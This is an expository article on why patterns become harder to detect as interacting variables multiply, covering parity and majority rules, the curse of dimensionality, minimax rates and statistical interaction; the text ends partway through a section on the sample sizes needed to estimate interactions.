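# Why patterns become harder to detect as more variables interact

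## What it means for a pattern to involve many variables

In statistics and learning theory, a pattern is a stable dependence among variables, where a variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as a temperature, a price, or the position of a switch. An environment that contains such a dependence is structured. Scientists, animals, and computer programs all usually detect less of this structure as more variables act together. The reasons are partly mathematical and partly to do with the limits of particular learners and the make-up of the world they observe.

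In the classic statement of the subject, *Science and Complexity*, Weaver (1948) argued that physics before 1900 mostly handled "problems of simplicity" with two variables, or at most three or four, such as the path of one ivory ball on a billiard table. Analysing the motion of two or three balls is much harder, and ten or fifteen take too much work to be practicable. With millions of balls on a very large table, the problem becomes easier again because statistical mechanics can predict averages, such as how many balls strike a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. The method works only because the balls move in a disorganized way, and it would fail if someone lined them up and sent them off on parallel paths. Weaver used the term organized complexity for the large class of problems that neither approach could handle. For example, the price of wheat depends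 on many variables that act on one another in a complicated but far from random way. Weaver considered the organization of the variables more central to these problems than their number.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, adopted Weaver's category and defined a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and their laws cannot easily work out how the whole behaves. *Complex systems*, a commentary on Simon's article, illustrates the definition with a watch, which has many parts but is still simple because the spring drives the gears and the gears drive the hands. The watch would become complex if the tension of the spring also changed the size of the minute hand's step.

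### A box of switches

Picture a box with *n* two-position switches on the front and a lamp on top. Chance sets the switches, over and over, and a learner writes down each setting and whether the lamp is on. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, use nearly the same set-up, a light bulb and *n* switches of which only some matter, to study how neural networks learn. The wiring inside the box could follow any of a great many rules, and three of them do most of the work in what follows. The lamp may copy switch A. It may follow the majority of A, B and C. Or it may follow their parity, which means that it is on when an odd number of them are up. (Parity on two switches is the "exclusive or" of logic, XOR: one or the other but not both.) With 1 for up or on, and 0 for down or off, the rules look like this:

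| A B C | Copies A | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under each of these rules the lamp is on in four of the eight settings, so how often it is on doesn't distinguish the rules. When switch A goes from down to up, the chance that the lamp is on rises from 0 to 1 under the copying rule and from 1/4 to 3/4 under majority, but stays at 1/2 under parity. Statisticians call this average change the main effect of a switch. Parity has no main effects, even though moving any one switch always changes the lamp, because half of those changes turn it on and half turn it off. Knowing two switches doesn't help predict the lamp under parity either, since it still depends on the third. Only the three together carry any information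 about the lamp, which information theorists call synergy.

A little algebra makes the difference exact. Write +1 for up or on and −1 for down or off. O'Donnell (2014) proves that every on/off rule then has exactly one expression as a sum of products of switches, each with its own coefficient:

- copying: *x*₁
- majority: ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃
- parity: *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, so each square can be read as its term's share of the total. In majority, the single switches together account for three quarters of the total and the triple product for one quarter, while in parity the triple product accounts for all of it.

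### Three things "number of variables" can mean

The ambient dimension, *n*, is the number of variables the learner observes or could observe: all the switches on the box.

The number of relevant variables, *k*, is the number of variables on which the outcome depends. Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, gives the usual test. A variable is relevant if changing it alone can change the outcome.

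The interaction order, *d*, is the size of the largest group of variables whose joint effect cannot be written as a sum of effects of smaller groups. In the expressions above, it is the number of variables in the largest product, so copying has order 1, while majority and parity both have order 3. The order always satisfies *d* ≤ *k* ≤ *n*.

Each of *n*, *k* and *d* can grow while the other two stay fixed. Adding 997 dead switches to the box with the copying rule raises *n* from 3 to 1,000 and leaves *k* and *d* at 1. To raise *k* alone, we can use a lamp of graded brightness and have each relevant switch add one unit of light. This additive rule has order 1 whether ten of the thousand switches contribute or all of them do. To raise *d* alone, we can keep three switches, all relevant, and change the rule. The order is 1 for the additive rule, 2 for a rule in which C decides whether the lamp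 copies A or B, and 3 for parity.

The lamp in the example is graded because *k* cannot grow indefinitely at a fixed *d* if the lamp can only be on or off. Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, asks whether an on/off rule must be complex simply because it has many relevant inputs, and the answer is a qualified yes. An on/off rule of order 1 has at most one relevant switch. For order 2 the maximum is four, because Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, cite an older limit of *d*·2^(*d*−1) and construct rules with 3·2^(*d*−1) − 2 relevant variables, and both formulas give 4 at *d* = 2. For large *d*, the best limit that Valyuzhenich reports is 4.394·2^*d*, so an on/off lamp that depends on a thousand switches must have an interaction order of at least 8. This constraint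 is weak, since 8 is far below 1,000, but it means *k* and *d* are not fully independent for yes-or-no outcomes.

The values of *n*, *k* and *d* together do not determine how easy a pattern is to detect. Majority and parity of three switches have the same three values, but majority is correlated with each individual switch, while parity is correlated with none of them.

The learner knows *n* but not *k*, and finding *k* can be as hard as finding the rule. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2024) considers parity rules when the lamp sometimes misfires at random. It shows that a fast method for even roughly estimating how many switches the rule uses would yield a fast method for learning sparse parities, which is a long-standing open problem.

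### Counting settings and rules

A box with *n* switches has 2^*n* settings, or configurations. A rule assigns "on" or "off" to each configuration, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible rules. Each extra switch doubles the number of configurations and squares the number of rules. Three switches give 8 configurations and 256 rules. Ten give 1,024 configurations, and the number of rules has 309 digits. In *Do additional features help or hurt category learning?*, Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues used drawings of amoebas with up to 16 two-valued features. They point out that 16 features allow 65,536 different examples. The number of ways to sort those examples into two categories has 19,729 digits.

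### What counts as detecting a pattern

A learner has detected a pattern if it predicts new cases better than chance. Both halves of that need some care.

A standard way to formalize "better than chance" is the weak learner, which *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) defines as one that keeps some fixed advantage over random guessing. But random guessing is the wrong baseline when one outcome is more common than the other. If the lamp comes on only when A, B and C are all up, a learner that always predicts "off" is right seven times in eight without detecting any pattern. The fair baseline there is the best constant prediction, which *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) uses.

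The words "new cases" matter because anyone can memorise old ones. Suppose a learner has seen six of the eight settings of a three-switch box. Four rules still fit, one for each possible pair of answers for the other two settings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through this case using bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell, and are either tasty or not. Whatever a learner predicts for the two untried bowls, it is entirely right under one of the four remaining rules, half right under two and entirely wrong under one, so its average error is 1/2. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove by counting that this holds generally. Among all the rules that agree with the observations so far, equally many give each possible answer for any unseen case.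 Data alone therefore never favour one prediction over another, so a learner has to start out preferring some rules to others.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that averaging over all 256 rules treats them as equally likely, which amounts to assuming from the outset that learning is impossible. Their argument seems right, and it counts against the conclusion some have drawn from this average, that all learning methods are equally good. A learner still does better than chance if its preferences suit the box in front of it.

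### Description length and randomness

Two other ideas often go by the name of complexity, and neither is the same as difficulty of detection.

Description length is the number of symbols needed to state a rule. A rule with a short description can still be hard to find. Suppose a box has 100 switches and a lamp that follows the parity of 20 of them. The rule fits on one line. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 switches from 100, so specifying the right set takes 69 bits, or roughly nine typed characters. But a program that tested a billion sets a second would need some 17,000 years to try them all, and a learner who has correctly identified 19 of the 20 switches still predicts the lamp correctly only 50% of the time. A rule can also have a long description and be easier to detect. If each of the 100 switches adds its own arbitrary amount of light to a graded lamp, the rule takes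 a hundred numbers to describe, but each of those numbers shows up as a main effect.

The parity rule is easy to find if the lamp never misfires and the learner already knows that the rule is some parity. Each observation is then an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations, finds the set of switches. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the computation time for that step as proportional to the number of observations times the square of the number of switches, which is trivial for 100 switches. The rule is hard to find when the lamp sometimes misfires, or when the learner has no reason to suspect a parity.

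Description length also depends on the language used. The 20-switch rule is short in a language with a word for parity, but it takes 524,288 entries in one that can only list the combinations that turn the lamp on. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and claim that any preference among rules can pass for a preference for simplicity, given a suitable language. Simon had made a milder version of this point in 1962, writing that how complex a structure is depends critically on how one describes it.

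If coin tosses control the lamp, its state is random and unpredictable, but there is no pattern to miss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to express this, which is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given record. For a record of coin tosses, the shortest program is almost never much shorter than the record itself; the chance of saving 20 bits or more is below one in a million. So for someone who has the switch settings, a thousand lamp states can be described in 69 bits and a brief instruction if parity controls the lamp, but take about a thousand bits if the coin does.

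A learner who has not found the right 20 switches cannot tell the two boxes apart. Edelman and colleagues note that observations from a parity rule look like random noise until the learner identifies the right set of variables. Cryptographers rely on the same effect when they use a short secret key to generate long strings that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues conclude that structure and randomness depend on the observer's computing power, and they propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract. On that view, how hard a pattern is to detect depends on both the pattern and the learner.

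### The argument in steps

The case for expecting detection to get worse runs as follows.

1. The possible configurations and rules multiply far faster than a learner's observations.
2. When variables interact, inspecting them one at a time can reveal nothing of the rule.
3. Inspecting them in combination requires a search, and the cost of the search climbs steeply with the number of variables.
4. Every learner can represent and test only a limited range of theories.
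5. Therefore, as more variables act together, detection degrades, unless the environment has some helpful structure.

Each added switch mathematically doubles the number of configurations. It is an empirical claim that the number of observations grows more slowly, but a safe one once *n* reaches a few dozen. This shortage of observations does not by itself make a pattern much harder to detect. If a learner knows that the lamp copies one of a thousand switches, each observation rules out about half the remaining candidates, so ten observations are nearly enough to identify the switch.

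It is also a mathematical fact that interactions *can* hide a rule completely, as the parity column above proves. How often real rules resemble parity more than majority is an important empirical question.

The search premise is only partly proven. The number of combinations follows from counting, but a large number does not rule out a shortcut, as Gaussian elimination shows. Edelman and colleagues report that, for noisy parities, researchers have proved that no algorithm in certain restricted families offers a good shortcut, and widely conjecture the same for all other algorithms. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) still treats the hardness of the general noisy problem as a conjecture. Accepting lower accuracy does not obviously make the search easier. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) proves, for worst-case data and under a standard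 assumption of complexity theory, that the search stays hard at any target accuracy above 50% if the learner must answer with a rule on *k* switches.

The limit on theories is an empirical premise about learners. Any learner with finite memory has such a limit, but it is different for a person and a large computer, and can be found only by measuring it.

The conclusion is a tendency with exceptions. Weaver's billiard problem gets easier somewhere between fifteen balls and a million, at least for someone content with averages. The "unless" clause is the most important part for explaining what we observe, because people plainly do learn things about environments with thousands of variables. Simon's explanation was that many real systems consist of weakly connected parts, which a learner can study more or less one at a time.

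## How many observations are needed as variables are added

Configurations multiply faster than observations. To work out how many observations a learner needs, we can replace the switches with dials that turn smoothly from 0 to 1, and the lamp with one whose brightness depends on the dials but also flickers a little at random. The learner has *N* observations of *n* dials and must predict the brightness at a setting it has not seen.

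### Bellman's grid

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s, while working on optimization. Suppose someone looks for the brightest setting by trying every combination of ten positions on each dial. One dial takes ten trials, two take a hundred, and *n* take 10^*n*. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis* (Donoho, 2000) repeats Bellman's figures of 10¹⁰ grid points for ten variables and 10²⁰ for twenty. If we know only that the brightness changes no faster than some fixed rate, then finding its maximum to within ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^*n* trials, as does computing its average or approximating it everywhere to the same accuracy.

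A learner who cannot choose the settings also runs out of neighbouring cases as dials are added to the grid. A million observations put an average of 10,000 in each cell with two dials, and one in each cell with six. With ten dials, they occupy at most one cell in 10,000, so a new setting almost always falls in an empty cell. Widening the cells helps little, because with many dials a wider cell includes settings that are far apart. A cube containing 1% of all possible settings spans 10% of each dial's range with two dials, 63% with ten and 79% with twenty.

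### Why the nearest case stops helping

Nearest-neighbour reasoning predicts a new case by copying the most similar old one. It relies on some old cases being much closer than others.

As the number of on/off switches grows, the distances between random settings of them vary less relative to the average distance. Let the distance between two settings be the number of switches on which they differ. Two random settings of *n* switches differ on *n*/2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. That is 2 give or take 1 for four switches, 50 give or take 5 for a hundred, and 5,000 give or take 50 for ten thousand. Among 1,000 recorded settings of a hundred switches, the nearest to a new setting typically differs from it on about 34 switches and the farthest on about 66.

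Now suppose the lamp copies switch A and the other 99 switches have no effect. The nearest recorded setting has A in the right position only about 66% of the time, so copying its result is right only that often. A million observations would raise this to about 74%. A learner who checked the switches one at a time would probably identify A from ten or so observations. The data contain plenty of information about the rule, but copying the nearest setting uses it poorly because it gives all hundred switches equal weight.

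Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved more generally that if the spread of distances shrinks towards zero relative to their average as variables are added, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. They also simulated a million random points in a cube. The farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest with one variable, roughly ten times with ten variables, and four times with twenty. In one simulation, the distances converged almost as fast even though every variable was correlated with every other.

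Real data can behave better than uniformly random data. Beyer and colleagues tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half the images lay within three times the distance of the nearest one, whereas in uniformly random data with 64 variables this would be true of practically every query. Their theorem also doesn't cover tightly clustered data when the new case falls inside a cluster. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, objected that arguments against nearest neighbours rest on over-restrictive assumptions, and built a search method that exploits the statistical properties of the data. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about how common such helpful data are.

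### The best possible rate for smooth rules

A cleverer method might need far fewer observations than nearest neighbours. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the limit for any method when the learner knows only that the rule is smooth. Let *s* be the number of derivatives the rule has, all of them bounded. With *s* = 1 the brightness changes at a limited rate, and with *s* = 2 its slope does too. The best achievable squared error then shrinks in proportion to

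*N*^(−2*s*/(2*s*+*n*)).

(Stone states the rate for the error itself, which has half this exponent.)

*The Manifold-Index Model* (Wu and Maggioni, 2026) gives a short derivation of Stone's rate. To predict the brightness at some setting, the learner fits the observations within a window of width *b* around it. The rule varies inside the window, which contributes a squared error of about *b*^(2*s*). The window holds about *N·b*^*n* observations, so the flicker contributes a squared error of about 1/(*N·b*^*n*). Narrowing the window reduces the first error and increases the second. Setting the two equal gives the best width, and substituting that width into either error gives Stone's rate.

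With all constants set to one, a squared error of 0.01 (a typical miss of 0.1) takes this many observations:

| Variables | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10 million | 32,000 |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 10 million |
| 20 | 10²² | 1 trillion |

For *s* = 2, the window can be at most 0.32 wide, because 0.32⁴ is about 0.01. It must hold 100 observations to average out the flicker. About 3.2 such windows cover the range of one dial, and 3.2^*n* cover all the settings of *n* dials. This is Bellman's grid with about three cells per variable instead of ten and 100 observations in each cell, so the number of observations needed grows tenfold with every two variables added.

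Jiao, Wu and colleagues show in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) that no method can beat this rate. They consider a rule that may or may not have a small bump in each cell of a grid. The bumps are unrelated, so an observation in one cell gives no information about the others. Because the rule is smooth, each bump is so low that random noise hides it until the learner has many observations in that cell. Without enough observations for all the cells, any method will get many of the bumps wrong.

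The proof shows that smoothness alone is too weak an assumption. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules* (2025) likewise concludes from such results that a learner in high dimensions needs to assume some structure. But the proof uses a worst case, a strange rule made of unrelated bumps, and does not show that rules in nature are like that. The figures in the table are not forecasts, since the true constants depend on the problem.

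The limit applies to learning the whole rule. Some questions, such as Bellman's original problem of finding the best setting, can need fewer observations. *Optimal minimization of an unknown function in a nonparametric multivariate regression model* (2026) reports that when the learner can choose where to observe and the function is shaped like a bowl (strongly convex), the best rates for finding its lowest point do not depend on the number of variables.

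### Do more variables always hurt?

In Scientific American's *The Heisenberg Uncertainty Principle of Social Science Modeling*, Ben Klemens calls the curse of dimensionality "as much a mathematical fact as the Pythagorean theorem". He notes that the largest ball that fits in a box fills 78.5% of it in two dimensions, 30.8% in four and less than 1% in nine, so a point chosen at random from a nine-dimensional box is almost never near the centre. He infers that a model with nine unknown quantities will almost never come close to the truth.

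The geometry is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the box containing a fitted estimate shrinks as observations accumulate. In ordinary linear regression, the squared prediction error is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by *N*. Keeping the same error when going from three coefficients to nine therefore takes only three times as many observations.

How much the extra variables cost depends on what the learner can assume. For twenty variables, a squared error of 0.01 and *s* = 2, again with constants set to one, the approximate numbers are:

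| Assumption | Observations |
|---|---|
| The rule is smooth | 1 trillion |
| The rule is a sum of 20 smooth curves, one per variable | 13,000 |
| The rule is smooth and depends on 3 known variables | 3,200 |
| The rule is a sum of 20 straight lines, one per variable | 2,000 |
| The rule is smooth and the data lie on a two-dimensional surface | 1,000 |

The second and fourth rows are additive rules. *Asymptotic equivalence for nonparametric additive regression* (2026) calls stronger conditions on the rule "the only way out of this curse" and describes additivity as a common one. Additivity helps so much because each observation carries information about all twenty curves, and the learner solves twenty one-variable problems instead of one twenty-variable problem.

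The third row assumes that the relevant variables are known, but they usually aren't. For linear rules, identifying them takes relatively few additional observations. According to *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression* (2024), the best squared error when *k* of *n* variables are relevant is proportional to *k*·log(*n*/*k*)/*N*. With ten relevant variables and the same target of 0.01, this comes to about 4,600 observations for a thousand candidate variables and 11,500, or 2.5 times as many, for a million.

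Donoho explains where the logarithm comes from. Any irrelevant variable can look relevant by chance, and the strongest of these false signals grows as variables are added. But it grows only like √(2 log *n*) for *n* variables, which is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand variables and 5.3 for a million. A learner can therefore search through any number of variables if it requires somewhat stronger evidence than that. Donoho notes that if this threshold rose much faster, automatic selection of variables would be hopeless.

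The logarithmic effect of adding variables is no longer small when observations are very scarce. *Minimax risks for sparse regressions* (2010) proves that the best achievable error rises sharply once *k*·log(*n*/*k*) becomes large compared with *N*. For a geneticist looking for ten relevant genes (*k*) among 20,000 (*n*), that quantity is 76, so 30 patients (*N*) would probably be too few even if the effects were perfectly linear.

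Results for curved rules are similar. Yuan and Zhou (2015), in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in High Dimensional Additive Models*, studied rules that are sums of a few smooth curves. When there are very many candidate variables, or the curves are smooth enough, learning the curves is no harder than learning straight lines. Otherwise, the rate is the same as for a single curve. If the rule can combine its *k* relevant variables in any smooth way, *k* replaces *n* in Stone's exponent. *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection* (2011) points out that, as a result, a learner can have enough data to identify the relevant variables but not enough to learn what they do. It can then collect more data on those variables alone. All these results count observations, not computing time, and interactions among the relevant variables can add a good deal to both.

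### When the data occupy few dimensions

The last row of the table concerns the data rather than the rule. Suppose hidden gears link a hundred dials so that the positions of two dials determine the rest. The learner still records a hundred numbers per observation, but the observed settings all lie on a two-dimensional surface.

One way to define the intrinsic dimension of such data is to count the cells of width ε that they pass through. If the count grows as about (1/ε)^*m* as ε shrinks, the dimension is *m*. The diagonal of Bellman's twenty-variable grid, for example, passes through 10 of the 10²⁰ cells. When all the data lie on such a line or surface, points have close neighbours again, and *m* replaces *n* in Stone's rate. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves that the best-fitting neural network of a suitable size achieves this rate, up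 to a logarithmic factor. Beyer and colleagues had already seen the same effect on distances. When they made every variable a weighted sum of the same two random numbers, nearest neighbours stayed as distinct with a hundred variables as with two.

This definition can mislead because it describes what happens as the cells become arbitrarily small. The settings of a box of switches are isolated points, so their intrinsic dimension is zero however many switches there are. Yet Beyer and colleagues count this as one of the worst cases for nearest neighbours, and it improves only when the number of observations approaches 2^*n*. Intrinsic dimension is also hard to measure. They could not measure it for two real data sets, because cutting each variable's range just once left most points alone in their cells.

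Real measurements also tend to scatter around a surface rather than lie exactly on it. Jiao and colleagues report that for one analysis of such data the rate still depends weakly on *n*, and that removing this dependence is an open problem. Wu and Maggioni assume instead that the data fill a thick tube around an *m*-dimensional surface, but that the outcome depends only on the nearest point of the surface. If the surface bends gently enough relative to the tube's thickness, and some other conditions hold, their method achieves a squared error of about *N*^(−4/(*m*+4)), which is Stone's rate for *s* = 2 with *m* in place of *n*. For a surface of fixed dimension and comparable shape, the number of observations needed grows only polynomially with *n*.

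### When extra variables help

Donoho contrasts the curse of dimensionality with three "blessings of dimensionality." The first is concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that depends a little on each of many independent variables tends to stay close to its average. Distances between cases therefore become more alike as variables are added, which makes it harder to tell cases apart by distance. The same effect makes totals more reliable, as with Weaver's millions of billiard balls.

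For instance, suppose there are two makes of box, and every dial reads slightly higher on one make than on the other, by a fifth of a standard deviation. With one dial, the best possible guess about the make is right 54% of the time. Someone who adds up the readings is right 84% of the time with a hundred dials and 98% with four hundred. Here each new dial brings independent evidence about the same question, and the learner knows which way the evidence points. (Whether extra features help people in the same way is a question for experiments.)

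The second blessing is that some problems have simpler answers for infinitely many variables than for a moderate number. In Donoho's example from the analysis of correlations, the answer for infinitely many variables is already useful with five. The third blessing arises when the variables are closely spaced samples of one continuous curve, such as the brightness of a spectrum at thousands of wavelengths, because more samples then give a finer picture of the curve. In an extreme case, a single long recording of a random process can be enough to estimate its spectrum, provided the process is Gaussian and its statistics do not change over time.

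### Which rules escape the curse

The number of variables, *n*, does not by itself determine how many observations a learner needs. Theorists have recently tried to identify the classes of rules for which *n* does not appear in the exponent of the required number of observations.

If a rule is so smooth that *s* equals *n*, Stone's rate becomes *N*^(−2/3), and a squared error of 0.01 requires 1,000 observations for any number of variables. But twenty bounded derivatives is a strong assumption for a rule in twenty variables. In the 1990s, Andrew Barron found another class of functions, defined by a condition on the frequencies that make up each function, that a learner can approximate equally fast in any dimension. Donoho recalls people saying that Barron had "cracked the curse of dimensionality", but Wu and Maggioni note that conditions of this kind can become more demanding as variables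 are added. They also note that the usual argument for applying Barron's condition to rules that depend on position along a straight line fails when the line is curved.

Jiao and colleagues discuss neural networks whose unusual building blocks let them represent any smooth function very compactly. This result is weaker than it sounds because the numbers inside such a network may need extreme precision, and a learner might not be able to find the compact representation from data.

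The most promising classes are those whose rules work in steps, but Wu and Maggioni warn that the steps themselves must also be restricted. A rule might first reduce a hundred variables to one number and then do something simple with it, but if the first step can be any smooth function, learning that step is still a hundred-variable problem. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) limit each step to a few inputs in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, and Favero (2025) gets similar results in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* for rules that are local or built up in layers.

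Learning can be impractical even when the rate has no *n* in its exponent. Wu and Maggioni point out that the constants in many of these results still grow exponentially with *n*, and that proving an accurate method exists does not provide one that runs in a reasonable time.

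## Interactions between variables and the data needed to find them

Additive rules need few observations because a learner can estimate each variable's effect separately. When variables interact, the effect of one depends on the values of others. Finding such a dependence usually takes more data, mainly because interactions tend to be smaller than main effects. The huge number of combinations to check matters less.

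### Splitting a rule into orders

We can write any rule with a numerical outcome as a sum:

outcome = constant + main effects + pair terms + triple terms + … + one term for all *n* variables

The constant is the average outcome. A main-effect term is how much the average shifts when one variable has a particular value. A pair term is what two variables together add beyond the constant and their main effects, a triple term is what three add beyond the constant, their main effects and their pair terms, and so on. Statisticians call this the factorial model, and they call every term after the main effects an interaction. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn that the name "interaction" is somewhat unfortunate. It means only that the variables' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and doesn't imply that, say, two causes of a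 disease act on each other in the body.

For switches and an on/off lamp, this is the sum of products from the first section, which mathematicians call the Fourier expansion. O'Donnell gives a simple formula for the coefficients. With switches and lamp again written as +1 or −1, multiply the lamp's value by the product in question and average over all settings. The result is the share of settings in which the lamp and the product agree, minus the share in which they disagree. Under majority, the lamp agrees with switch A in six of the eight settings, so the coefficient of A is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. It agrees with the product of A and B in four settings, which gives 0, and with the product of all three in only two, which gives −1/2. Here are all eight coefficients for majority, for parity, and for a lamp that is on only when all three switches are up:

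| Term | Majority | Parity | All up |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 0 | −3/4 |
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A × B | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A × C | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B × C | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A × B × C | −1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |

In the majority rule, the triple term corrects the sum of the main effects. When all three switches are up, the main effects add up to 1.5, and the triple term brings the total down to 1, the value for "on". The all-up rule has terms of every order, all equally large.

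O'Donnell also proves that these products are uncorrelated when all settings are equally likely. A learner can therefore estimate any one coefficient without knowing the others. But for a lamp of graded brightness, the learner cannot infer the interactions from the main effects, because any set of main effects is compatible with any set of pair terms.

### Curves and interactions

A curved response to one variable is not an interaction. Suppose a lamp's brightness is the square of dial 1 plus the square root of dial 2. Both responses are curved, but turning dial 1 has the same effect at every setting of dial 2. If the brightness is instead dial 1 times dial 2, the response to each dial is a straight line, but its slope depends on the other dial, so the two interact. Berrington de González and Cox write the case without interaction as *a*₁(*x*₁) + *a*₂(*x*₂), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ can be curves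 of any shape. A switch can't have a curved effect, because it has only two settings and a straight line fits any two points. In a rule about switches, every departure from a weighted sum is therefore an interaction.

Learners can easily confuse an interaction between two variables with a squared effect of one of them when the variables move together. If dials 1 and 2 usually stand at similar positions, the square of dial 1 is nearly the same number as the product of the dials, and it takes a lot of data to tell which one the lamp depends on.

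Whether variables interact also depends on which variables the learner records. The product *x*₁*x*₂ equals ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)², so someone who recorded the sum and difference of the dials would find two curves and no interaction. Similarly, the parity of two switches is a main effect for someone who records whether the switches match. Berrington de González and Cox discuss this problem for variables that act as coordinates, where another set of coordinates might describe the response better. They see no general reason why the natural axes of a response should line up with the variables someone measured. In such cases, they suggest, it may be best to estimate the response as a whole instead of dividing it into main effects and interactions.

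### Interactions that depend on the scale

The interaction order also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. If a lamp's brightness is the product of twenty positive dial readings, the logarithm of brightness is the sum of the logarithms of the readings, so the rule has interaction order 20 for brightness but order 1 for its logarithm. A learner who thinks of taking logarithms therefore needs only as much data as an additive rule requires.

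Whether two factors interact can depend on how the measured quantity relates to the underlying quantity of interest. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this issue for psychology, where experimenters measure, for example, the probability of recalling a word but care about the strength of the memory. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the point with a 100 km drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

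A change of scale can even reverse the sign of an interaction. Berrington de González and Cox cite a study of lung cancer in which smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos. The figure was 10.2 for non-smokers exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for people exposed to both. If the extra risks added up, the combined figure would be 30.9, and if the risks multiplied, it would be 221. The combined risk is thus slightly more than additive, though not by a statistically significant amount, and much less than multiplicative. Biology seldom determines which scale is right, but the purpose of a study can. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on the number of extra cases, so the additive scale is the relevant one. On that scale, smoking adds roughly as much risk for asbestos workers as for anyone else.

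In a crossover interaction, the effect of one variable changes direction depending on another. Changing the scale of the outcome cannot remove this interaction if the change preserves the order of outcomes. Under an additive rule, moving a switch up always changes the outcome in the same direction, and stretching or squeezing the scale preserves that direction. In a large British study that Berrington de González and Cox describe, use of one type of hormone therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. Parity is the extreme case, since moving any switch reverses the effect of every other.

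Majority is much closer to an additive rule, because the lamp turns on when the number of switches that are up reaches two. Rescaling the lamp's on/off output cannot recover that number, but a learner who models the rule as a sum with a cutoff does not need a three-way interaction term.

Wagenmakers and colleagues looked at how often published interactions would survive a change of scale. Of 66 statistically significant interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four were crossovers. Most of the others were borderline cases, in which one factor seemed to have no effect at one level of the other. (The all-up rule is like this, because switch A has no effect while B is down.) These survive a change of scale only if the effect is exactly zero, which is hard to establish from data. Many of the interactions in that literature might therefore disappear if researchers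 chose a different scale. In a survey of 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, only four recognised a removable interaction. Berrington de González and Cox nonetheless advise against counting only crossovers as real, because crossovers are relatively rare and other interactions can be important in practice.

### How many terms there can be

The number of possible terms of order *d* is the number of ways to choose *d* variables from *n*:

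| Order | *n* = 20 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 190 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 166 million |
| 4 | 4,845 | 41 billion |
| 5 | 15,504 | 8.3 trillion |
| All orders, with the constant | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰¹ |

For switches, each term has one coefficient. Terms for variables with more values need more coefficients. If each variable has ten possible values, a pair term needs 9 × 9 = 81 coefficients and a triple term needs 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

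A learner who has to estimate every coefficient needs observations in proportion to the number of coefficients. With the same target as before (a squared error of 0.01, constants set to one), each coefficient requires 100 observations. Twenty switches therefore require 2,000 observations for the main effects alone, 21,000 with the pair terms and 135,000 with the triple terms as well. A thousand switches require 100,000, 50 million and 17 billion. If most coefficients are zero or negligible, the learner needs far fewer observations, but has to find which coefficients are large enough to matter.

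### Why one interaction can take 16 times as much data

Even when a researcher knows exactly which interaction to look for, estimating it can take much more data than estimating a main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman multiplies two factors of four to get the number in the title of his blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

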